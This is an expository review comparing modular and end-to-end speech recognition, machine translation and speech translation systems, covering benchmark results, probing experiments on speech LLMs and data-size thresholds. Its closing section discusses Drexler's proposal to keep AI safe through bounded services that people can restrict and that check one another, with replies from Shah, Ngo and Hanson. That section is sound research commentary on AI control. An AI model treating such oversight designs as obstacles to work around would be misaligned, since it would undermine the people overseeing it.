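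One of the sentences is "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us." The French verb has to agree with "calls", even though "mother" is closer. In the reference translation, "appels" is five words before the verb, and a five-word language model uses only the previous four. Isabelle and colleagues think that escaping such limits was a key factor in the network's success. But these limits can't be the whole explanation. The phrase-based systems' neural score could normally have used "calls", which is within the window of 11 English words around "should". These systems still failed all three sentences in which another noun came between the subject and the verb, while the network got all three right. The neural score came from a much smaller network and was only one of many scores, so it may have been too weak or the others may have outweighed it.

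Isabelle and colleagues also tested Google's new network, which had more layers and far more training data, and it got 68% right. In a smaller trial of 35 sentences, Google's earlier phrase-based system, which presumably also had a great deal of data, got only 4 right, while Isabelle and colleagues' own phrase-based system got 6. The trial was tiny, but it supports the idea that a single network improves more with additional data than a modular system does.

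Phrase-based systems did better in two respects. The phrase-based system translated three of six common idioms acceptably, while the network trained on the same data translated none. A phrase table can store an idiom with its translation. Phrase-based systems also left out fewer words, because their search has to account for every word of the source sentence. Attention has no such rule, and the Croatian omissions rose from 35 to 49. Google partly restored the rule by giving a higher score to translations whose attention had covered the whole source. Together with a correction for length, this raised BLEU by up to 1.1 points on its English–French development set.

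### How much data does a network need?

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, gave the best-known evidence that single networks need large collections of translations. They trained English–Spanish systems on 0.4 million to 386 million English words, doubling the amount each time. With the least data, the network scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based system 16.4. Their scores were equal at about 15 million words, and at 24 million the network led by 25.7 to 24.7. With all the data, it led by 31.1 to 28.4. Adding a language model trained on two billion extra words raised the phrase-based system to 30.4, still below the network's score.

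When trained on the smallest collection, the network translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into fluent but unrelated Spanish about a coordinating body and the announcement of self-determination. A phrase-based system with too little data tends to leave words untranslated, so the reader can at least see that something is wrong.

Networks also translated unfamiliar subjects poorly. Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems on one kind of text and tested them on others. When both systems were trained on medical documents, the network scored 3.9 on legal texts and the phrase-based system scored 10.2. A network trained on the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls."

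Even in these experiments, the amount of data was not the only thing that mattered. When trained and tested on the same kind of text, the network won on computer manuals with 3 million words of training data but lost on legal texts with 18 million.

Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the threshold was due more to the settings than to single networks themselves. Developers had chosen the usual settings for large collections, and Koehn and Knowles had not adjusted them for small ones. Sennrich and Zhang took a collection of German–English talks with 3.2 million words and repeatedly halved it to 100,000 words, or about 5,000 sentences. They started from settings close to Koehn and Knowles's and changed them step by step.

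| System | BLEU with 100,000 words | BLEU with 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the earlier settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Newer network design and standard training methods | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| Subword list cut from 14,000 units to 2,000 | 12.1 | not tested |
| Smaller training batches | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| Much stronger dropout | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| Other settings tuned for little data | 16.6 | 32.8 |
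| **Phrase-based system** | **15.9** | **26.6** |

The subword list matters because the network has to learn a vector for every unit. In a small collection, many units in a list of 14,000 occur only a few times. Splitting rare units into shorter pieces leaves fewer vectors to learn and gives the network more examples of each. *Dropout* switches off random parts of the network during training so that it can't simply memorise its examples. The strong version switched off half of the neurons in some layers and also hid 30% of the words, much as masking hides parts of a recording in speech recognition.

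With these changes, the network beat the phrase-based system at every data size Sennrich and Zhang tested. It also did so on a Korean–English collection with 2.3 million English words, scoring 10.4 against 6.6. Sennrich and Zhang put the earlier threshold at over 100 million words, but in Koehn and Knowles's own figures it is 15 to 24 million. The new threshold is at or below 100,000 words, which is at least 150 times lower than 15 million.

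This doesn't mean that 100,000 words are enough to train a useful translator. One sentence about people whom the Spanish never conquered came out as "these people was the only one that has never been doing by the spaniers". The experiment was also a little easier than working with a language that really has so few translations, because both systems could use a development set of 7,584 sentences, more than the 5,000 they trained on, and the rules for splitting words came from the full collection.

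All the networks in the table were single networks, and when trained on 100,000 words they ranged from useless to slightly better than the phrase-based system. The early ones therefore did badly with little data mostly because of how they were trained. The same may be true of some early speech networks, such as the 2019 attention network trained on 100 hours without masking.

The result is evidence against the prediction that modular systems do better when data is scarce, but the comparison was not a fair test of that prediction. The phrase-based system had no neural component, so the two designs did not have equally powerful learners. Neither system had extra text, although using such text was one of the modular system's main advantages. By then, single networks could also use such text through *back-translation*, in which a second system translates text from the target language into the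 source language and the network trains on the resulting pairs. The target side is human writing, so the network learns to produce good sentences even if the source side has mistakes.

How similar two languages are can matter more than the amount of data. Biesialska and colleagues compared a phrase-based system with a Transformer in 2019. From Spanish to Portuguese, with 4.5 million sentence pairs, the phrase-based system scored 65.0 BLEU and the Transformer 58.4, which back-translation raised only to 59.5. From Czech to Polish, with half as many pairs, the Transformer scored 11.7 and the phrase-based system 9.9. Biesialska and colleagues point out that Spanish and Portuguese are much closer to each other than Czech and Polish are, by a statistical measure of language distance. If two languages put similar words in a similar order, choosing phrases separately loses little. The phrase-based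 system also had a lot of extra Portuguese text, so similarity may not be the only reason it did better on that pair.

### The old parts' jobs, learned in sequence

A single network has to learn fluency, word translation and word order from the same examples, and it seems to learn them one after another. In *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) saved networks at many points during training and examined their translations from English into German and Russian. They measured how predictable the output was with N-gram models, its quality with BLEU, and how much its word order differed from the English with word alignments.

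Early in training, the networks' output depended little on the source sentence. For the first 500 steps, the English–Russian network produced only the ten most frequent units of Russian text. It then began to produce common pairs and longer phrases, which were more predictable than real Russian according to the N-gram models. Koehn and Knowles's smallest network produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the source, which looks like the output of this stage.

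In the second stage, the source sentence quickly gained influence, and the translations became accurate but followed the English almost word for word. BLEU was already good after 20,000 of the 80,000 steps and rose by only 0.4 points during the last 40,000. During those last 40,000 steps, the word order kept shifting from the English order towards natural Russian, and this third stage continued even after BLEU had stopped improving.

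The network may omit some words because it hasn't fully learned word order. Russian can't express "axis configuration" in the English order, and early in training the network left out "configuration". A developer who stops training when BLEU levels off may therefore stop before the network has learned to handle such phrases.

Voita and colleagues found the same sequence in an LSTM network and in a Transformer trained as a language model on source and target sentences joined together. This suggests that the old division reflected real differences between jobs within the task, and that some of those jobs are easier to learn than others. Joint training removed the need to build a part for each job, but the network still has to do them all. The sequence doesn't show that a trained network contains three separate parts, since these measurements concern its output rather than its inner workings.

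The stages also have a practical use. Fast translation networks that produce all their words at once learn better from simple examples. Voita and colleagues trained one on translations from a half-trained network, which follow the source word order more closely. It scored more than 1 BLEU point higher than one trained on translations from a fully trained network.

### Text translation in 2025 and 2026

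By the mid-2020s, the comparison with phrase-based systems was largely over. The main public test of translation systems is the yearly competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which covered 30 language pairs in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

Many entrants now adapt a large language model to translation, and that model's earlier training on ordinary text does much of what the separate language model once did. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme of the 2026 conference, lists a 235-billion-parameter translation model from Yandex. Yandex also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate it.

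Other entries again divide the work among several parts. Samsung's Relay-MT combines several language-model agents, and Wayfinder combines translations and then checks the result. AdaptiveMT has a controller, an executor and a reducer for translating whole documents. These parts differ from a phrase table or a reordering model because a language model can translate a complete text by itself. A system's entry in the competition doesn't prove that dividing the work improves the translation.

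In a simpler division, one model writes several translations and another chooses among them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that do this, and says that human judgements will replace the preliminary ranking. A system that picks translations by an automatic estimate of quality can raise its score without readers rating its translations any higher, as happened when Google trained its network to raise its BLEU score.

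Some teams also still use hand-made knowledge, particularly for languages with few translations. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced new translation directions from English into Belarusian, Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, among others. One team added dictionaries to its English–Belarusian system and refined the translations in several rounds. Another gave a language model explicit linguistic knowledge. A third entered Apertium, which translates between Northern Sámi and English with dictionaries and rules and does not need a large parallel corpus.

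## Does it help to drop the transcript between recognising speech and using it?

The experiments on speech recognition and text translation seldom compared modular and end-to-end systems with equally strong parts. Phrase-based translators, for example, never contained a learner as powerful as the networks that replaced them. Speech translation allows a better test because engineers still build both kinds of system. In the modular kind, called a cascade, the only interface is the written transcript, which a recogniser passes to, nowadays, a large language model (LLM). The same LLM can also be the core of a speech LLM, which takes in the audio directly. Little else has to change between the two designs, so if removing an interface improves a system by itself, the improvement should appear here.

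The transcript also differs from the older interfaces in being ordinary writing, which is what LLMs learn from. Engineers devised tied triphone states and phrase tables for their own systems, and few other models could use them. A transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, but it lets a cascade use the strongest text models available.

### The yearly speech translation contests

The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) holds a yearly competition whose oldest task lets systems use the whole recording before they translate it. IWSLT's *Offline ST track* (2026) accepts both designs and defines "end-to-end" strictly. An end-to-end model may not produce a transcript or any other intermediate discrete representation, and its developers must have trained every part it uses on speech translation. A system that uses a separate language model to rescore its output doesn't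 qualify.

Around 2020, direct systems began to match or beat cascades in some studies (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025, *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs*). But cascades were ahead again in the 2024 and 2025 competitions, especially cascades that joined a strong recogniser to an LLM. Cascades also dominated the 2026 task for simultaneous translation, where systems translate while the speaker is still talking (Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026, *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment*). Only one team entered a direct model, so the 2026 results are better evidence of what teams chose to build than of which design translates better.

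One reason for that choice is that a cascade is easy to upgrade. Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues kept the recogniser from their 2025 entry but replaced the translation network with Qwen 3.5, an LLM with 27 billion parameters. They also changed the rule for when the translator may output words. None of this required new training on speech. On scientific talks translated from English into German, the score on XCOMET, a neural network that rates translations out of 100, rose from 86.9 to 91.1. A score based on character matches with a reference translation fell slightly, from 60.2 to 58.9.

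Some teams build both designs. In *KIT's Offline Speech Translation and Instruction Following Submission for IWSLT 2025*, Koneru, Züfle and colleagues (2025) describe a translation cascade in which an LLM merges the transcripts of several recognisers before another step translates the result. They trained a single end-to-end model for a different task, following spoken instructions.

Transcript errors also harm translation less than they used to, because recognisers make fewer of them. Replacing the recogniser's output with a correct transcript added 29 BLEU points in Kumar and colleagues' 2014 tests and about 3 in Tran and colleagues' 2022 tests. In *Simultaneous Translation with Offline Speech and LLM Models in CUNI Submission*, Macháček and Polák (2025) found that it raised the score only from 38.5 to 39.8 for conference talks translated from English into German. The three studies used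 different languages and kinds of speech, so the figures give only a rough idea of the trend. But if perfect recognition adds so little on such talks, a direct model can gain little on them just by avoiding recognition errors.

### The shortage of translated speech

A direct translator needs recordings paired with translations, which are scarce and expensive to make, as *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2025 Simultaneous Speech Translation Translation task* (2025) points out. A cascade can learn from transcribed speech and translated text, which are both far more common. For English to German, IWSLT's standard list of permitted training data for 2026 has seven collections of translated text but only two of translated speech. For English to Japanese, it has five and one.

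Developers of direct models get around the shortage mostly by using transcripts and text during training. *GMU Systems for the IWSLT 2025 Low-Resource Speech Translation Shared Task* (2025) describes systems for languages with little data, built on SeamlessM4T, a large network that Meta had already trained on a great deal of speech. For Tunisian Arabic, Maltese and Quechua, text translators did better than direct speech translators, so the team trained the direct network on several tasks at once. This raised its score by 2 BLEU points for Tunisian Arabic and by about 0.7 for Quechua. For Irish, adding artificial translated speech made the results worse.

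Koshkin and colleagues went further and used a cascade to produce the training data for their direct model, Hikari. A recogniser transcribed 62,300 hours of English audio, an LLM translated the transcripts, and a third program matched the words of each translation to the moments when the speaker said the corresponding English words. So although Hikari doesn't need a transcript when it translates, it learned from translations that were made from transcripts. Koshkin and colleagues also trained it to transcribe English. When they left out that task, translations became worse and slower in all three target languages.

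So the shortage doesn't rule out direct models, but it makes them harder to compare with cascades. A direct model trained on a cascade's output may learn the cascade's mistakes, including any that come from missing tone. In that case, the model has access to the audio but hasn't been trained on good examples of how tone should change a translation.

### Hearing to Translate

Papi and colleagues compared the designs much more broadly in a test suite called Hearing to Translate. They ran 22 systems on 16 collections of speech, in 13 translation directions between English and other languages. Twelve were cascades that joined each of four speech networks (Whisper, Seamless, Canary and OWSM) to each of three LLMs (Aya, Gemma 3 and Tower+). Another four were the same speech networks translating directly, without an LLM, and the remaining six were speech LLMs. Papi and colleagues chose models with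 fewer than 32 billion parameters and used them as released.

Most of the collections have no reference translations, so the evaluation used a version of XCOMET that doesn't need them. Any translation in the wrong language got the worst possible score. When scores differ by two points, human judges agree with the ranking about 90% of the time, so smaller differences are less likely to matter to readers.

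The scores below are for translation from English. FLEURS and CoVoST2 consist of recordings of people reading sentences aloud. The other two columns cover European Parliament speeches and YouTube videos with background noise.

| System | Design | FLEURS | CoVoST2 | Parliament | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 84.5 | 91.4 | 66.2 |
| Canary + Aya | Cascade | 93.6 | 86.4 | 92.3 | 66.1 |
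| Seamless + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| OWSM + Aya | Cascade | 91.8 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech LLM | 94.4 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 66.3 |
| Voxtral | Speech LLM | 94.7 | 85.0 | 91.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speech LLM | 82.2 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 38.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Speech LLM | 71.0 | 61.0 | 68.3 | 39.8 |
| Seamless | Direct, no LLM | 88.6 | 87.4 | 77.1 | 26.6 |
| OWSM | Direct, no LLM | 51.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 25.3 |

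Papi and colleagues conclude that cascades are the most reliable design overall, and that the best speech LLMs match or beat them in some cases. On each of these four tests, the best speech LLM and the best cascade scored within two points of each other. The gap between the weakest systems is wider. On FLEURS, all twelve cascades scored between 91.7 and 93.6, while the six speech LLMs ranged from 71.0 to 94.7. Joining two good ready-made models nearly always produced a good translator of clear speech, while connecting audio to an LLM by training worked well for some developers and badly for others.

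The recogniser still limits how well a cascade can do. The cascades with Seamless did well on clear speech but scored about 36 on the YouTube videos, where cascades with Whisper or Canary scored about 65. Seamless also did badly on those videos by itself, and an LLM can't restore words that are missing from the transcript.

OWSM is the most useful case for the dispute over interfaces. It scored 51.7 on FLEURS when it translated speech directly. When it produced a transcript and Aya translated that, the score was 91.8, 40 points higher despite the added interface. Evidently OWSM already recognised the words well enough but lacked skill with language, as Papi and colleagues also suggest. In this case, using a stronger model for translation mattered far more than any information lost in the transcript.

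Human judges ranked the systems similarly overall, but the ranking was less consistent across languages. For each of eight translation directions, five native speakers scored 60 sentences, giving each a mark out of 100. The cascade of Canary and Aya averaged 81.7, Voxtral 80.4 and Seamless 78.3. The cascade's lead came from translation into English, particularly from Italian, where it scored 90.4 to Voxtral's 81.0. In translation from English, Voxtral was ahead for three of five languages. Voxtral also left out words more often, with ten omissions to the cascade's six, but these counts are small.

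The automatic scores agreed moderately with the human ratings overall, with a correlation of 0.46, but were poor at ranking different translations of the same sentence.

### Noise, dialects and long recordings

Papi and colleagues also tested conditions that might favour one design.

| Condition | Systems that held up best |
|---|---|
| Background noise | Speech LLMs, except Spire |
| Two languages in one sentence | Voxtral, and cascades with Whisper |
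| Stuttering and repetition | Voxtral, DeSTA2, and cascades with Whisper |
| Regional accents | Seamless, alone or in a cascade |
| Recordings several minutes long | Cascades with OWSM or Canary, and Voxtral |
| Emotional speech | Cascades, and Qwen3-Omni |

Speech LLMs had their clearest advantage on noisy recordings, though background voices lowered every system's score by at least 38%. When Papi and colleagues read the output, they found that the recognisers in cascades often invented text. The LLM couldn't check this text against the audio, so it translated the invented text and sometimes made the errors worse. The interface view predicts such errors when a system commits to a transcript too early, and Sperber and Paulik had expected them on recordings that are hard to hear.

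Direct translation also seems to work better for Chinese dialects. Whisper's score was 4.6% lower on regional dialects than on standard Mandarin when it translated by itself, but 38.9% lower when it wrote a transcript for Aya to translate. Voxtral's score dropped by 17.8%. Both Whisper systems used the same speech network, so the transcript may have lost information that the network had. But a small drop can also mean that a system was poor to begin with. OWSM had the smallest drop, 1.8%, and was the worst translator in the study.

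Cascades handled long recordings better than Qwen2-Audio and DeSTA2, which lost more than 90% of their scores when they had to translate whole talks instead of single sentences. LLMs are trained on many long texts, and a cascade gives its LLM text to translate. Voxtral, which also translates directly from audio, did as well as the cascades. It encodes the audio in pieces and joins them before its LLM begins to translate, so the LLM can use the context of the whole talk. The other two models therefore failed because of how their developers built and trained them, not because of a limit of direct translation.

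### The same language model in both designs

Most of the systems in Hearing to Translate used different LLMs, so their scores reflect both the effect of the transcript and the quality of the LLM. Papi and colleagues therefore built more cascades with Qwen3, the LLM on which Qwen3-Omni is based.

| XCOMET | Qwen3-Omni | Whisper + Qwen3 | Best of four cascades with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
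| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| Parliament, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Parliament, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| YouTube, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

Qwen3-Omni beat the cascade with Whisper on every test, by an average of 1.9 points. This comparison is unfair to cascades, since their developers can choose a better recogniser than Whisper. Against the best cascade for each test, Qwen3-Omni was ahead on five of seven, and its average lead was 0.5 points. That comparison slightly favours cascades, because nobody knows in advance which recogniser will suit a given test.

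This comparison comes closest in the study to removing the transcript and changing nothing else, and it slightly favours the direct model. However, Qwen3-Omni's developers had trained its LLM further on speech, while the cascades used Qwen3 as it was. Tran and colleagues had found that the benefit of joint training disappeared once the separate parts also got suitable extra training. Qwen3 received no such training here, so the direct model's lead of one or two points is probably an upper estimate of the gain from dropping the transcript on clear speech.

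In February 2026, Billa used the same idea to test whether a speech LLM behaves differently from a cascade at all. He paired each of three speech LLMs with a cascade that used Whisper as the recogniser and the same LLM. If the transcript contains everything a task needs, both systems should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. He compared their answers one by one, because two systems can each be right 80% of the time and still fail on different questions.

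Billa measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two systems sort news stories into four equally common topics, they would agree on 25% by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.93. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

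| Agreement with the matched cascade (kappa) | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Emotion | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Ultravox was nearly indistinguishable from its cascade on news topics. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On common-sense questions with five possible answers, that figure was 85%, and their kappa was 0.78. For comparison, two cascades that differed only in the size of their recogniser had kappas of 0.93 to 0.98 on the tasks that need only words.

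The result depended heavily on using the same LLM in both systems. When Billa compared Ultravox with a cascade built on a different LLM, the kappa on common-sense questions was only 0.65. Much of that disagreement came from the choice of LLM, though it could be mistaken for an effect of hearing the audio on how Ultravox reasoned.

Qwen2-Audio did diverge from the matched cascade, but its answers were not better. On judging whether film reviews were positive, its kappa was 0.54 with the matched cascade and 0.62 with an unmatched one. On sarcasm, agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.05, and Qwen2-Audio was right on 52.8% of clips, when guessing would give about 50%.

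The shared errors are weaker evidence for a hidden transcript than they seem. In 81% of the news stories that Ultravox and its cascade both got wrong, the transcript was correct. Both systems had the right words but made the same mistake about the topic, for example by labelling a story about Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of technology. Any system that passes the right words to the same LLM would probably do that, whether or not it forms anything like a transcript. Shared mishearings are stronger evidence. In one question, both systems misheard "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

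### Looking for a transcript inside the network

Billa also looked for text inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. One of his methods was to use *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal signals. If a probe can predict which letters the speaker's words contain, the signals must carry that information. He collected the signals at nine layers while the networks processed 1,000 recordings.

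In Ultravox, the probe recovered 3% of the characters at the first layer and 20% at the last, so text seemed to form gradually. In Qwen2-Audio, it recovered 50% at the first layer and 29% at the last, which suggests that the audio encoder had already done much of the recognition before the first layer. Even in Whisper, which is built to produce transcripts, the same kind of probe recovered only 26% at the last layer.

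Another method, the *logit lens*, needs no training. An LLM's final step turns its internal signals into probabilities for the next word. Billa applied that step to the signals at the audio positions, where the model isn't meant to output text, and looked at the words it produced. At Ultravox's last layer, 34% of these words appeared in the real transcript. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the output included "the House of Commons in July".

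He then gave this rough text to a second copy of Ultravox's LLM to test whether it was enough to answer with. It was enough for news topics, which a few keywords can identify. The copy got 88.1% right and Ultravox got 86.7%. On film reviews, where one "not" can reverse the meaning, the copy got only 51.3% right, against Ultravox's 84.2%. On common-sense questions, the copy got 33.1%, against 66.9%. Ultravox must therefore have used much more than the words the lens could recover.

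Finding text in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, so Billa tested this with *erasure*. The internal signal at each moment is a list of about 4,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The method finds the directions in this space that best predict some property, such as the first word of the recording, and removes them at every layer he had probed. If the network depends on that information, its accuracy should fall. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much accuracy falls regardless of which directions are removed.

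| Removed from Ultravox | News topics | Film reviews | Common sense | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9% | 86.1% | 70.4% | 40.8% |
| 159 directions that predict the first word | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 159 random directions | 78.9% | 84.6% | 58.6% | 18.9% |
| 2 directions that predict pitch and loudness | 70.0% | 70.4% | 50.8% | 37.7% |
| *Guessing, if all answers are equally common* | *25%* | *50%* | *20%* | *14%* |

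Qwen2-Audio's performance also fell to zero when Billa removed the model's text directions. He concludes that both networks build an internal text representation and cannot work without it.

The zeros are suspicious, though, because a network that had lost only the speaker's words could still guess, and would get about half of the film reviews right. A score of zero suggests that it stopped giving usable answers at all. Billa applied the erasure both while the network processed the recording and while it generated its answer, so he may have removed its ability to produce words as well as its information about the recording. The result shows that the network needs those directions. It is less convincing as proof that the network needs a transcript, and any system that answers questions about words has to represent them somehow.

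The probes and the lens are stronger evidence that speech LLMs turn sound into something like text. If so, joint training recreated part of the text interface that engineers had removed. Unlike a real transcript, the recreated version can represent several possibilities at once and keep some information about pitch and loudness.

### Why two studies disagree about noise

Noise hurt Billa's cascades less than it hurt the speech LLMs, the opposite of what Papi and colleagues found. With other voices as loud as the speaker, his best cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points on the tasks that need only words. The speech LLMs lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on film reviews and common-sense questions. On film reviews, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2 points ahead of the cascade in quiet conditions but 5.6 points behind it in this noise.

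Both studies used Whisper, took their background voices from the same collection, and included Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, but their tasks differed. Billa's systems only had to pick one of a few answers, so a transcript with several wrong words was often good enough. A translation system has to translate every word, and a sentence invented by the recogniser ruins the result. Billa also used synthetic voices for these tests, which may be easier for Whisper to distinguish from background voices than real ones.

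So neither design is more robust to noise in general. When the user wants a short answer, a recogniser with broad training like Whisper's protects the LLM from most of the noise. Passing on only the recogniser's best guess is riskier when the user wants everything the speaker said.

### Tone and emotion

Most speech LLMs have so far made poor use of tone, although a direct model should have its largest advantage there. Billa tested them on recognising emotions in lines from the television series *Friends* and sarcasm in clips from television shows.

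| System | Emotion (seven choices) | Sarcasm (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Ultravox | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2% | 61.0% |

The cascade judged emotion from the transcript alone, yet only Gemini equalled it. The words of the actors' scripted dialogue convey much of the emotion, so this test may understate how much tone helps. Gemini's 8-point lead on sarcasm is the strongest evidence in the table that a model used tone. But a stronger LLM might also detect more sarcasm from the words alone, and Billa couldn't build a cascade with Gemini's LLM to check this because Google doesn't release it.

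The information was still inside the networks, since probes could recover loudness well and pitch to some extent from the last layer of both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Removing these two properties from Ultravox lowered its accuracy on emotion and sarcasm by only 3 to 4 points, so it had apparently made little use of them. Billa blames the training, since most examples can be answered from the words. He suggests training on pairs of recordings with the same words in different tones, such as a sincere and a sarcastic "great", because a network could not distinguish them by the words alone.

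In Hearing to Translate, cascades also handled emotional speech better than every speech LLM except Qwen3-Omni. That test measured whether a system translated the words properly when actors laughed, whispered or sounded sad. It couldn't measure whether the translation conveyed the emotion, because XCOMET compares only written text. A direct model that used a gentler word because the speaker sounded upset might score no higher for it.

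Evaluations of spoken output can get closer to this. Entrants in a 2026 competition built speech-to-speech translation systems to convey what speakers mean to do with their words, such as reassure or object. Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026) report in *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* that even the best system was 1.2 points below human performance on a five-point scale. They add that current systems aren't designed to prioritise this kind of accuracy. A model that uses tone well could therefore improve on them substantially.

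### Live conversation

In live speech, delay matters as well as accuracy, and the next part of a cascade can't use words until the recogniser has settled on them. Macháček and Polák also tested their translator with the correct transcript and no recognition delay, and its average lag behind the speaker fell from 3.9 to 2.5 seconds. Quality improved by only 1.4 BLEU, so for live translation the wait for the transcript was arguably a bigger problem than the errors in it.

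Koshkin and colleagues built Hikari to avoid that wait. At each step, which covers 80 milliseconds of sound, it either writes part of the translation or emits a label that means "wait". It learned when to wait from the timing of its training examples, so it needs no separate rule. Hikari has 0.76 billion parameters, and some of its competitors at IWSLT 2026 were up to 38 times larger. The table compares its English-to-German translation with that of two strong cascades from the competition, one from Nvidia and one from Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues.

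| Test | Hikari, BLEU | Nvidia, BLEU | Iranzo-Sánchez, BLEU | Hikari, lag | Nvidia, lag | Iranzo-Sánchez, lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference talks (ACL) | 29.1 | 45.0 | 44.9 | 1.4 s | 4.4 s | 4.4 s |
| Business news (Bloomberg) | 33.6 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 2.1 s | 2.2 s | 4.5 s |
| YouTube (Yodas) | 34.1 | 29.6 | 27.3 | 2.0 s | 6.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Scientific talks (MCIF) | 33.5 | 37.9 | 36.8 | 1.9 s | 1.9 s | 3.9 s |

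The direct model, Hikari, clearly won on YouTube speech, where it was more accurate and faster, but lost on the other three tests. The systems differed in more than whether they used a transcript. Hikari's small size put it at a disadvantage, while its training on podcasts may have suited the YouTube test better than the talks. Nvidia's cascade was as fast as Hikari on scientific talks and scored higher, so using a transcript doesn't always make a system slow.

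A system's size can affect its speed more than whether it uses a transcript. Papi and colleagues timed the best systems of each kind, and the two slowest were Qwen3-Omni, which doesn't use a transcript, and a cascade with Aya. Both took about 30 times as long as speech networks that translate without an LLM. Voxtral was up to 33 times faster than the two slowest systems.

Listeners also sometimes care more about translation quality than speed. Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues' 2025 entry was much quicker than that year's winning system, but its translations were worse, and human judges clearly preferred the slower system. People listening to a lecture can tolerate a few seconds' delay, but in a conversation with a voice assistant, the same delay comes before every reply. An ordinary transcript also omits the pauses and hesitations that help show whether the user has finished speaking.

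## What the change implies for AI systems built from separate parts

The replacement of modular speech recognisers and translators now figures in a larger dispute about AI safety. Some researchers hope to build very capable AI from many limited systems that people can check and combine. Others reply that a single system trained as a whole will perform better, as it did in speech and translation, so anyone who insists on separate parts will fall behind.

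### Drexler's services and the replies

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed the best-known design based on separate parts. He expects general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task. Some services create new ones, so the collection can take on any task without a single system that does everything. Drexler considers this safer than a single general agent because people can restrict each service's information and resources and have services check one another's work.

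One of Drexler's examples of a system with a bounded goal is Google's neural translator, whose only task is to translate the sentence it receives. That translator is also one of the single networks that replaced a modular system. Drexler sees no conflict with his design, because end-to-end training is one way to produce a service and the design needs boundaries only between services. Speech recognition and translation lost boundaries inside each service.

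Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects the boundaries between services to disappear too. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Shah writes that a system trained end-to-end "will work better than a structured approach" wherever developers can build one, and cites computer vision and language processing as examples. He thinks services will come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but that a single agent will then outperform them at most tasks. Shah later added that the end-to-end system does better only above some level of data, model size and computing power, and that this level is higher for harder tasks. The revised claim fits the speech results better, since hybrids were more accurate when recordings were scarce.

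In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that the services Drexler proposes would be hard to make safe individually if they were powerful, and hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent if they were weak. He also argues that many tasks are hard to divide. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He doesn't object to modules that a system develops for itself, but he expects systems to be uncompetitive if people must specify the modules' roles and interfaces, or even understand them.

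Drexler responds to this kind of objection in his report. He argues that a system that drives cars, holds conversations and does research has so many different inputs, outputs and goals that it is unclear what training it "end-to-end" would mean. He also argues that a separate part can learn things that are rare in any one task. For example, children seldom chase balls across roads but often chase them in playgrounds, so a separate model of human behaviour could learn about it there and help the car. Large language models have weakened this second argument, because a single model trained on very broad data can also carry knowledge from one setting to another.

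Hanson, an economist, defends Drexler by comparing services with firms. A firm tends to make a component itself if it must fit closely with the firm's main decisions or if a contract for it would be hard to write, and otherwise does better to buy it. Hanson adds that beginners in software often overestimate how easily they can build large systems without internal structure. Particular kinds of systems have become more or less integrated many times, and he doesn't think such changes are much evidence of a general trend.

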